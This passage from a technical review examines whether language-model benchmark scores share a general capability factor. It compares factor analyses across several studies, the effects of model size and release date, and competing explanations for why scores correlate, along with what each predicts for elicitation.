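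The results of the separate tests were less consistent. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices barely correlated with the benchmark average (0.09) but correlated strongly with ARC-AGI-2, a later version of ARC-AGI (0.87). The researchers conclude that their tests also measure abilities beyond the general factor. That may be right, but the ARC-AGI-2 correlation is based on only six models. They expected two other correlations to be high because each paired a test with a benchmark of the same ability, but these were only 0.43 and 0.24, and neither differed reliably from zero. Ten models are too few to add the three tests to the factor analysis, so their loadings on the general factor are still unknown.

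### Eight factors from 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, ran the evaluations themselves. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models (models with post-training in following requests) from 24 families on 44 tasks, and averaged each score over three versions of the prompt. They argue that a single average hides what a model is good at, and their analysis produced eight factors:

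- general language understanding
- entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- instruction following
- questions in specialist domains
- social and ethical judgment
- precision in reproducing exact details
- graduate-level reasoning

These groups often cut across the usual task categories. GPQA and TriviaQA are both short-answer benchmarks, but GPQA loaded on the graduate-level reasoning factor and TriviaQA on the long-document factor. Mathematics problems and a summarization task both loaded on the precision factor, perhaps because a small mistake ruins the answer in both.

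Such labels are easy to overinterpret. Maimon and colleagues used language models to propose the names from descriptions of the tasks with the highest loadings, then refined the names by hand. They also used one model, DeepSeek-R1, to grade all 19 tasks that required written answers. If DeepSeek-R1 gives higher grades to a certain style of writing, models that write in that style would score higher on many tasks at once, and this could appear in the factor analysis as a skill.

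### Six structures fitted to single questions

The studies above all analyzed total scores. Hardy and colleagues instead analyzed answers to individual questions, using 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on Hugging Face. Its six benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyze together, so they drew 400 small random samples of questions and fitted the competing structures to each.

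Besides the four structures compared earlier, they tested two more. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others. It predicted withheld answers as well as the bifactor structure did, with an AUC of 0.95, but it had the worst fit (an RMSEA of 0.09) because it implies that benchmarks don't correlate. The other was a bifactor structure whose specific factors could correlate with each other. It had the best fit (an RMSEA of 0.04), but its AUC was only 0.77, which suggests that it fitted chance patterns.

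Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor structure because it did well on both measures and is fairly simple to interpret. It also improved significantly on every simpler structure in all their samples. They accept that the more flexible version would probably fit better with more questions per benchmark, but they would not take a better fit as proof that it describes the models correctly.

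The preferred structure still leaves a lot unexplained. Its comparative fit index was 0.80, well below the usual cutoff of 0.95, although that cutoff comes from studies with far fewer participants and questions. In human data, bifactor models tend to overstate the general factor, and nobody has checked whether the same happens with language models.

The specific factors also varied in reliability. On a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent measurement, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, instruction following had 0.68 and mathematics had 0.62. The other four specific factors were between 0.25 and 0.29, so samples of this size barely measured them.

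All six structures assume that the factors explain every correlation between questions. Once we know a model's score on each factor, whether it answers one question correctly should not help predict whether it answers another correctly. Hardy and colleagues tested this for each pair of questions and found many correlations that the factors did not explain. Every structure underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. The clearest overestimate was of the relationship between IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, and MuSR, which tests informal reasoning that combines many pieces of information. This may be because some training practices help with one and hurt the other.

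The leftover correlations show where the structures fail, but not why. One possible cause is a shared habit, such as ignoring the required answer format or favoring a particular option in multiple-choice questions. If a habit has a loading of 0.3 on each of two otherwise unrelated questions, it adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their correlation. Such habits can affect questions from every benchmark, so some of what looks like general ability may be skill at taking this kind of test.

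These details matter most near the top of the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for model size, type of tuning and submitter. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%.

### Why the counts run from one to eight

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number of factors | Result |
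|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors, together 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve the fit | One general factor (65.6%) and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and a threshold of 85% of the variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
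| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor (75%) |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 for each pair of benchmarks | About 15 benchmarks | No factor count | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of structures specified in advance | One general factor and six specific factors |

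**Retention rule.** The choice of rule can change the count even when the data stay the same, as it did with Zhu's leaderboard.

The Kaiser rule is especially likely to keep too many factors when a table has nearly as many tasks as models, as Maimon and colleagues' does. If all 60 × 44 scores were random noise, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would still exceed 1, and the largest would be around 3.2. Requiring the factors to cover 85% of the variance also raises the count. In the ten-benchmark study in the table, one factor covered only 75%, so this threshold would have required at least two.

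The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on its choice of benchmarks. A narrow ability shows up as a factor only if several tests measure it. If only one test measures it, it is part of that test's residual. A set of 44 tasks can include many more groups of similar tests than a set of ten.

The language modeling factor that Burnell and colleagues found depends on four tests of text prediction and grammar, which are missing from the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used and from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It also depends on the models in the sample. Only eight of the 29 had instruction tuning, which correlated positively with the reasoning factor (0.44) and negatively with the language modeling factor (−0.50). These correlations are plausible because instruction tuning trains a model to produce useful answers and moves it away from predicting ordinary text. A sample of only instruction-tuned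 models would probably show less separation between the two factors.

Correlations between benchmarks rise when the models in a sample differ more in general ability. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 entirely because of a general factor. If the standard deviation of general ability is halved and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to about 0.40. Specific abilities then make up a larger share of the differences between models, and a second factor is more likely to pass the threshold.

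Epoch AI's examples of how much the range can vary are METR's time horizons, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024. If benchmarks in the same category also tend to cover the same years, some of the gap Epoch AI finds between 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them reflects those shared years rather than shared skills.

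Weak models also score close to chance on hard tests. Submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard answered about 30% of GPQA questions correctly on average, when guessing would get 25%. Most of the variation in their answers is therefore luck, which may be one reason the GPQA factor was so unreliable.

The general factor can look minor in an analysis of single questions and dominant in an analysis of benchmark scores, even when the models and questions are the same, because averaging many questions cancels out most of the luck in each one. Suppose general ability accounts for 16% of the variance in answers to each question, a benchmark's specific skill for 4%, and luck and quirks of the question for the remaining 80%. Two questions from different benchmarks then correlate at only 0.16. If each benchmark has 100 questions, the 80% shrinks to 0.8% in the average score, and the two benchmark scores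 correlate at 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.008) = 0.77.

Ilić and Gignac found a milder version of this. The mean correlation was 0.63 among their six shortest tests, compared with 0.73 among all twelve.

Data on single questions also let researchers estimate a specific factor for each benchmark, which they can't do with one total score per benchmark. Hardy and colleagues included one specific factor for each of their six benchmarks by design, so the number of specific factors isn't a finding about how many abilities the language models have.

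### How much disagreement remains

The published correlations allow a rough comparison that doesn't depend on any retention rule. The plain sum of a model's standardized scores is one possible summary of them. If there are *k* tests with a mean correlation of *r*, that sum accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first principal component explains at least as much variance as any other weighted sum of the scores, so the number of tasks and their mean correlation set a minimum for its share. For Burnell and colleagues, with 27 tasks and a mean correlation of 0.56, the minimum is 58%. For Ilić and Gignac it is 75%, and for Epoch AI it is also about 75% if the mean correlation is close to the median. Burnell and colleagues found three factors and Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, but both datasets therefore contain a dominant shared dimension, though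 it is noticeably weaker in Burnell and colleagues' older and smaller sample.

The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found are correlated. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, while reasoning and language modeling correlate at 0.22. A single higher-order factor that explained these correlations would have a loading of about 1.0 on comprehension, 0.5 on reasoning and 0.4 on language modeling. The result is compatible with a general factor, but not with one that determines everything, because a model's language modeling ability would be a weak predictor of its reasoning ability.

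The disagreement is sometimes only about what counts as a factor. Parallel analysis of Ilić and Gignac's data gives one factor, while their final model has two named factors. The total is five if we also count the three pairs of tests with extra links, since each pair shares something the others don't.

The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues report are the hardest result to reconcile with the other analyses. They assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so their result is poor evidence against a general factor. It is also weak evidence for eight separate skills, because the sample was small and the rule for keeping factors was lenient. A much better test would be to apply parallel analysis to their scores and then allow the factors to correlate.

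There is still disagreement about whether the specific abilities are mostly noise. If they are, a single score is enough for nearly every purpose. Hardy and colleagues could measure the instruction-following and mathematics factors on the Open LLM Leaderboard fairly consistently after accounting for general ability, which suggests that these two are not mostly noise.

The test batteries used by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, and Hardy and colleagues don't measure persuasion (whether a model can change people's minds) or self-modeling (whether it can predict its own behavior). We therefore can't use their correlations to estimate how strongly either ability would load on the general factor.

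## How much of the factor is model size and release date

Later models are better than earlier ones at most things, and larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same generation. In a sample that spans several years, two abilities can therefore correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. If mathematics and translation scores each correlate at 0.7 with release date and share nothing else, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which could be mistaken for decent evidence of a common ability.

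Partial correlation estimates what is left after removing a third variable. The analyst predicts each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracts the predictions, and correlates the adjusted scores. For benchmarks *x* and *y* and release date *t*, this gives

$$r_{xy \cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\, r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xt}^2)(1 - r_{yt}^2)}}$$

If two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.7 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for date is (0.8 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.61, so most of the correlation remains. If the two benchmarks correlated at only 0.49, their partial correlation would be zero.

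Studies can also control for variables other than release date. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for a fine-tuned model's performance on the kind of data it was trained on, then checks whether its results on unfamiliar datasets still correlate with each other. Without this control, the correlations would mostly show that strong models do well everywhere.

### Removing parameter count

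Model size predicts scores for some abilities better than for others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of parameter count explained 81% of the variance in scores for factual knowledge stored in the model, but only about 50% for linguistic competence.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports the largest test of how much model size contributes to the general factor. It uses the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models did worse than the average human rater. The tasks range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects that people swap.

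For each task, Kearns fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score from its parameter count, starting at the score expected from random guessing. Parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After he subtracted these predictions, the mean rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. About three quarters of the average correlation therefore had no simple connection to parameter count.

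Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a proxy for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between language models on that factor. His "structured capabilities model" lets size influence each factor and relates factors to scores through an S-curve instead of a straight line. The largest factor in this analysis accounts for only 41% of the common variance.

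That comparison changes two things at once. Kearns also fitted models with only one of the changes:

| Relation between factors and scores | Size included | Largest factor's share of common variance | Misfit (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% | 0.088 |
| Straight line | Yes | Not reported | 0.089 |
| S-curve | No | 41% | 0.062 |
| S-curve | Yes | 41% | 0.068 |

With the S-curve, the largest factor's share is 41% whether or not the model includes size. The fall from 72% therefore comes with the S-curve, and nothing in the table suggests that it is due to size. A similar transformation raised the share in Zhu's data, so using one isn't a reliable way to show that a general factor is absent.

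Including size improved two measures of statistical fit that penalize extra parameters. This is good evidence that size helps predict scores, but a general ability that grows with size would produce the same improvement. Size also leaves more than half of the variation in the dominant factor unexplained, which is a lot if one is just a proxy for the other.

However, parameter count is only part of scale. Developers can train two seven-billion-parameter models on very different amounts of text, and Kearns did not adjust for training data or release date. Differences in training data and release date may account for some of the remaining 0.48.

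### Removing release date

Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Release date explained 50.5% of the differences between models on the first factor. When Zhu sorted 409 configurations into two clusters, the clusters differed mainly in overall strength. The stronger cluster's median release date was only six months later (March 2026, versus September 2025), but its average score on the leaderboard's overall index was nearly three times as high.

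Across the 96 configurations with complete scores, subtracting the date trend from every benchmark lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

Before the analysis, Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points, and later reported that the prediction had failed by a tenth of a point. Zhu had based the threshold on Kearns's fall from 72% to 41%, but later acknowledged misreading that fall as the effect of correcting for size. The drop was 24.1 points when the analysis used one row per base model, and 16.5 points among 58 models with known training compute.

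We could not tell how much of the factor is due to date even from a precise estimate of the drop in its share of the common variance. Suppose a set of benchmarks shares exactly one factor, and date accounts for 90% of it. Adjusting for date removes most of the factor, but its share of the common variance is 100% both before and after. In Zhu's 58 models, removing training compute as well as date gave a *smaller* drop than removing date alone, 9.3 points instead of 16.5. The more likely explanation is that the smaller factors shrank too. Zhu suggests instead that the two predictors split the variance they share, but removing both takes out at least as much variance as removing date alone.

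Krakauer reports correlations, which are easier to interpret, but he covers only 19 models. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. After he removed the date trend, all ten correlations were still positive, with a mean of 0.71, and the first principal component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an earlier mean of 0.82, which comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, a first component with 90% of the variance and nearly equal loadings implies a mean of about 0.87 before the trend was removed.

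Both studies removed a straight-line trend. If progress sped up or slowed down during the period, some of the date effect is still in the adjusted scores.

### Models of similar strength

Statisticians call the drop in correlations among models of similar strength range restriction. If two benchmarks correlate at *r* entirely because of a general factor, and only the factor's standard deviation shrinks, to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is

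$$r' = \frac{r u^2}{r u^2 + 1 - r}$$

A correlation of 0.8, for example, falls to 0.2 when the spread in general ability shrinks to a quarter.

Picking the top ten models by average score lowers the correlation further, because a model that is weak in mathematics makes the list only if it is strong elsewhere. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites Perlitz and colleagues, who found that agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared, how many, and whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top.

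Adjusting for date is a form of range restriction. In the first example, two benchmarks correlate at 0.8. If a single ability produces all of this correlation, each benchmark has a loading of √0.8 = 0.89. Since each benchmark correlates at 0.7 with date, the ability must correlate with date at 0.7 / 0.89 = 0.78. Adjusting for date therefore removes 61% of the variance in the ability, so *u*² is 0.39. The formula gives a new correlation of 0.61, which matches the partial correlation calculated earlier.

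A drop in the correlation from 0.8 to 0.61 is what we would expect if one ability affected scores on both benchmarks and improved over time. Only a drop to around zero would suggest that release date produced the whole correlation.

Zhu also argues, less formally, that the date trend contains real progress, because later models come with newer data, algorithms and post-training. If every developer adopted a training method in 2025 that improved reasoning in both mathematics and programming, adjusting for date would remove much of that shared improvement. Date adjustment is therefore a poor way to measure how capable a model is, though it is useful to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, since the trend can't help with that choice.

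To test whether elicitation raises several abilities at once, it makes more sense to control for model size than for release date. Elicitation doesn't change the parameter count, but post-training has improved over time, so removing the date trend may also remove some of the effect being tested.

### The reported fall from 92% to 64%

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and calculated the first component separately for each. His four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

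| Period | Models | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He links the last drop to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. He thinks developers used to build models in the same way, which raised all scores together, and then began to specialize.

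The last period contains only four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would account for around 60% of the variance on average by chance. The observed 64% is therefore consistent with no general factor, a weak one, or a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the result descriptive. When he pooled all the models up to each date, the first component's share stayed above 90%.

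Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The first two eigenvalues for the last period add up to 4.44, although all four can total only 4. The first is 64% of 4, or 2.56, and the second is given as 1.88, which Krakauer takes as a hint of a second factor. The second eigenvalues in that table appear to be too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. Correcting this lowers the last period's value to 1.41 and the first period's from 1.24 to 0.83, so only the last period still passes the Kaiser rule. The paper also once gives 28 pairs for six benchmarks instead of 15, and reports 42% coverage for a table with 246 of 546 cells filled, which is 45%, but neither error affects the conclusions.

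Saturation could also have contributed to the drop. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, which left little variance to correlate.

The earlier decline has somewhat better support. On five benchmarks, with GPQA Diamond added, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer argues that release date can't explain this because there is almost no trend within a six-month period. The third period lasted six months, but the second lasted thirteen, and he estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so the second period would have had higher correlations even if the models hadn't become more specialized.

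When Krakauer subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as further evidence of specialization, with trade-offs between abilities. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. Removing what the five benchmarks have in common leaves remainders that roughly cancel out for each model, so a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. With equal loadings, the mean correlation has to be −1/4. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate positively (0.59), as do GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). These exceptions are more informative because they suggest two groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

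### Predicting a withheld benchmark

If the general factor were only model size or release date, scores on other benchmarks would not improve a prediction that already used size and date. Kearns and Zhu both ran relevant tests.

Kearns withheld each of his 19 tasks in turn, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and predicted the top 20%. Parameter count alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components of the other 18 tasks gave 1.47, and his structured capabilities model gave 1.16. Both methods that used the other tasks beat parameter count on all 19 tasks.

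The results for those two methods are much closer. Kearns's model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). One task, working out when someone could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the averages.

Zhu ran a similar test on four "economic" benchmarks (including GDPval), which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools. The table shows how much of the variance in scores each set of predictors explained for models not used in the fitting.

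| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

The rise from 46% to 77% is the clearest sign that models of similar size and age still differ in ways that show up across many benchmarks. The 77% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the eleven predictors include close relatives of the withheld benchmark, such as a second test of work in a computer terminal. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once.

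The increase from 77% to 81% is small but probably real under linear methods, where the three factors lowered the squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055). With two methods based on decision trees, which predict by sorting models into groups according to score thresholds, the three factors raised the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more weight because the tree methods were less accurate to begin with and 96 rows is little data for them.

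The extra information doesn't seem to be specific to economic work. Using three factors helped slightly more on the eight other benchmarks (0.048 on average) than on the economic ones. After date adjustment, parallel analysis kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded together on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. A general knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers also loaded on that factor, at 0.69, which is higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" is a doubtful name for it.

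## Why scores correlate, and what each explanation predicts for elicitation

Model size and release date don't fully account for the correlations between benchmarks. A single underlying ability could cause them, but so could component skills that many tests share, abilities that help one another develop, broad training data, or developers who pay to improve everything at once. These explanations predict different results when someone elicits better performance from one model.

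### One underlying ability

According to the single-ability explanation, benchmarks are all imperfect measures of the same ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings from different places rise and fall together because temperature causes all of them, and a factor analysis of the readings would recover temperature.

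Psychologists call a latent variable of this kind reflective. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes a formative variable, by contrast, as a consequence of test performance. *We Can Boost IQ* uses socioeconomic status as a comparison, which is also formative. A raise at work improves a household's status score but doesn't give anyone in the household another year of schooling.

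If general capability is a common cause of benchmark scores, as temperature is of the readings on different thermometers, raising it in a model should raise every score. If it is instead a summary of separate abilities, as socioeconomic status is of income and education, improving one ability raises the model's general score but may leave its other abilities unchanged.

Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may share a "common underlying efficiency" in processing information and solving problems, but they don't specify what it consists of. Similarly, after a century of work, psychologists still don't agree on where the human general factor comes from. Van der Maas and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the single-ability explanation.

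Ilić and Gignac mention precision, catching errors in multi-step problems, and handling symbols when discussing why mathematics questions had the highest loading. They expect models that are better at these things to do better on many other tasks too. Their explanation is closer to one based on several component skills than to one based on a single ability.

### Overlapping processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson worked out this alternative in 1916, in response to Spearman. He proposed that the mind contains many elements, or bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, every bond is equally likely to be sampled, and Thomson argued that the positive manifold can be explained without a general factor.

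Imagine 1,000 independent processes that all vary equally from model to model. Test A uses a random 500 of them and test B a random 800, so about 400 processes contribute to both. If each score is the sum of the processes it uses, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{400}{\sqrt{500 \times 800}} = 0.63$$

In general, tests that use fractions *p* and *q* of the processes correlate at √(*pq*), or √*p* × √*q*. The one-factor model has the same form, since it treats a correlation as the product of two loadings. An analyst would therefore find a general factor with loadings of 0.71 for test A and 0.89 for test B, even though the processes are unrelated. The loadings depend only on how many processes each test uses.

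Process overlap theory, a newer version of sampling theory by Kovacs and Conway, distinguishes executive processes that many kinds of task require from processes specific to one domain. In a language model, the shared processes might include keeping track of a long text or checking intermediate steps, though nobody has established a list.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to sampling theory because it predicts high loadings mainly for complex tests, yet some very narrow tests also have them. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all the empirical claims behind these objections are robust, and they think some overlap between tests is inevitable because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

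### Abilities that help one another

Van der Maas and colleagues prefer a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from explanations, for example, and what the child learns makes new words easier to pick up. They borrow the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

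$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the current level of ability *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is its growth rate, and *K*<sub>i</sub> is the limit it would reach alone. *M*<sub>ij</sub> is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others, *x*<sub>i</sub> = *K*<sub>i</sub> + Σ *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>.

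When four abilities have unrelated limits of equal spread and every *M*<sub>ij</sub> is 0.2, the final levels of any two correlate at 0.67. A one-factor model with four loadings of 0.82 gives the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues prove this equivalence for equal interactions in general, so the correlations alone could not distinguish the two models.

An intervention could distinguish these explanations. Raising the limit of one ability by 1 eventually raises that ability by 1.25 and each of the others by 0.42, a third as much. A change to a single general ability would raise all four equally.

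Under mutualism, a gain in one ability can spread to the others, but only while the model is learning. Further training might allow this, but a new prompt or scaffold can't, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

Gilles Gignac, the coauthor of the language model study above, has criticized mutualism as an account of human intelligence. He argues that the human general factor is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism implies that correlations should start low and strengthen through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Researchers could check whether correlations strengthen during language model training by testing saved copies of many models from early and late in pretraining.

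### Broad data and broad spending

Krakauer points to two causes of correlated scores that have no close parallel in human testing. Developers train their models on overlapping internet text, and they optimize for benchmarks they know about.

A larger or cleaner collection of web text usually contains more mathematics, code and history. Models trained on more of it would do better in all three subjects, even if knowing one is no help with another. Training text that all models share can't produce correlations by itself, because it doesn't explain the differences between models.

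Krakauer tried to tell whether benchmark scores correlate because of a shared mechanism or because of the particular models in the population, by checking whether the same benchmarks cluster together in different periods. After he removed each period's general factor, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while several negative correlations persisted. He calls the results mixed. With only seven models in each period, the fall could be chance, and the negative correlations come mostly from removing the general factor.

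Epoch AI describes two hypothetical worlds, a "deep" one where one ability governs every task and a "contingent" one where developers work on each ability separately. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep world better, since they were trained on fairly uncurated web text and still beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

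The contingent world can reproduce the usual correlations exactly. If the amount a developer spends accounts for 70% of the variance in each ability, and luck and local decisions that are independent for each ability account for the other 30%, then every pair of abilities correlates at 0.7 and the general factor measures spending.

Epoch AI leans slightly toward the contingent world, partly because a weak second component in its data separates Anthropic's models from others. It sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy investment in specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That evidence isn't decisive either, because developers might buy specialized data and still find that training on it helps with unrelated tasks.

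The post proposes testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. The selection of benchmarks is also biased, because benchmarks tend to attract attention when top models do badly on them. A strong correlation on a truly unfamiliar task would still count against the purest version of the contingent world, in which a model is good only at what its developer paid for.

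### Predictions for one model

| Explanation | What the general factor measures | Expected result of more elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | The amount of that ability | If elicitation raises the ability, every benchmark rises in proportion to its loading |
| Overlapping processes | How well a model's processes work on average | Benchmarks rise if they use the improved processes |
| Mutualism | The result of abilities helping one another during learning | The targeted ability rises most, and others follow only if learning continues |
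| Training data | How much broad, good text the model learned from | Skills rise if the change happens to bring them out |
| Developer spending | Total investment | Only the targeted abilities rise |

Factor analysis allows a more exact version of the first row. A model's standardized score on benchmark *j* is λ<sub>j</sub>*g* + *s*<sub>j</sub>, so the change after elicitation is

$$\Delta z_j = \lambda_j \, \Delta g + \Delta s_j$$

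If elicitation acts only through the general factor, the last term is zero and the gain on benchmark *j* is λ<sub>j</sub> × Δ*g*. The table shows these gains for three benchmarks when *g* rises by 0.5, alongside a pattern that would suggest a specific effect. Gains are in standard deviations of the scores across models.

| Benchmark | Loading | Gain if only *g* rises by 0.5 | Gain from a mostly specific effect |
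|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

No single change in *g* explains the gains in the last column. The best fit is a rise of 0.38, which predicts gains of 0.34, 0.30 and 0.11, too little for A and too much for B and C. The training that produced the observed gains mostly taught the model things specific to benchmark A.

Even if the single-ability explanation is right, an ability with a low loading will barely improve. If scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the predicted gains are 9, 8 and 3 points. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7, so a 3-point gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point takes about 5,000 questions per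 test, or fewer if the model answers the same questions before and after elicitation. If persuasion or self-modeling has a loading of 0.3, small studies could easily miss a real change.

However, proportional gains wouldn't prove that a single ability exists. If a random 100 of Thomson's 1,000 processes each improve by 0.2 standard deviations, test A rises by 0.45 and test B by 0.57, the same ratio as their loadings. But if the improvement affects only the 100 processes that A uses and B does not, A rises by 0.89 and B not at all. In the overlap model, the pattern of gains depends on how widely the improved processes are used. The distinction between one large ability and many small processes may not matter much for safety, since a broad improvement in either counts as co-elicitation.

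Hardy and colleagues describe a regression that could estimate general and specific effects separately. It gives a variable such as model size one coefficient for the general factor and another for each benchmark's specific factor. An analyst could include the type of post-training as another variable.

### Loadings from different models

The loadings in the proportional-gains prediction come from comparisons between models, but the prediction applies them to changes within a single model. Van der Maas and colleagues warn that psychologists have often made mistakes by drawing inferences from one of these levels to the other. The amount of practice, for example, may explain much of the difference between strong and weak chess players but almost nothing about how any player chooses a move.

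According to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, the standard theory of general intelligence includes the assumption that a factor found by comparing people also operates inside each person. It therefore predicts that a higher level of the factor will help across many tasks. Schmiedek and colleagues tested people daily and found a much weaker general factor within persons than between them, which suggests that the assumption needs checking in each case.

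To test whether differences between language models predict the effects of elicitation, researchers can estimate each benchmark's loading on the general factor twice, once from score differences between models and once from the score changes that many separate elicitation steps cause in the same models. If a benchmark's loading is 0.8 by one estimate and 0.2 by the other, its correlation with general capability across a leaderboard is a poor guide to how elicitation will change its score.

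### Measurement invariance

A comparison before and after elicitation also assumes that the test measures the same thing both times. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a definition from Meredith's work in 1993. For a test score *X* and a latent ability ξ,

$$F(X \mid \xi, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

where *F* is the distribution of scores. Among test takers with the same level of the ability, in other words, the scores must follow the same distribution whichever group they belong to. Here the groups are models before and after elicitation.

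Formatting errors are a common way to violate invariance. For example, a model might know 60% of the answers but score 40% because it loses a third of them by ignoring the required format. If a sentence added to the prompt fixes the format, the same model scores 60%. Its knowledge hasn't changed, so the test isn't invariant, and an analyst who assumes it is will report a large gain in ability.

A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires equal loadings but allows the baseline score and the noise to differ. That isn't enough here, because a prompt that adds five points to every score, whatever the model's ability, leaves the loadings unchanged and still looks like a gain in general ability.

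A formatting fix also raises scores on every benchmark that uses that format. Multiple-choice tests in history, law and physics could all improve without any change in what the model knows or how well it reasons. Results in a persuasion study, where the model talks to a person, would not improve.

This is a good reason to measure each ability in more than one way. Kearns treats benchmark scores as evidence of a capability only if tests of that capability agree with one another and their correlations distinguish it from other capabilities. If elicitation raises scores on a multiple-choice planning test but not on a planning test in a simulated environment, the gain is probably specific to multiple-choice questions.

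### Practice and training gains in people

Psychologists have studied whether practice and training raise general ability or only particular test scores. They often use the method of correlated vectors, which correlates subtests' loadings on the general factor with the average gains on those subtests. A high positive correlation suggests that general ability rose.

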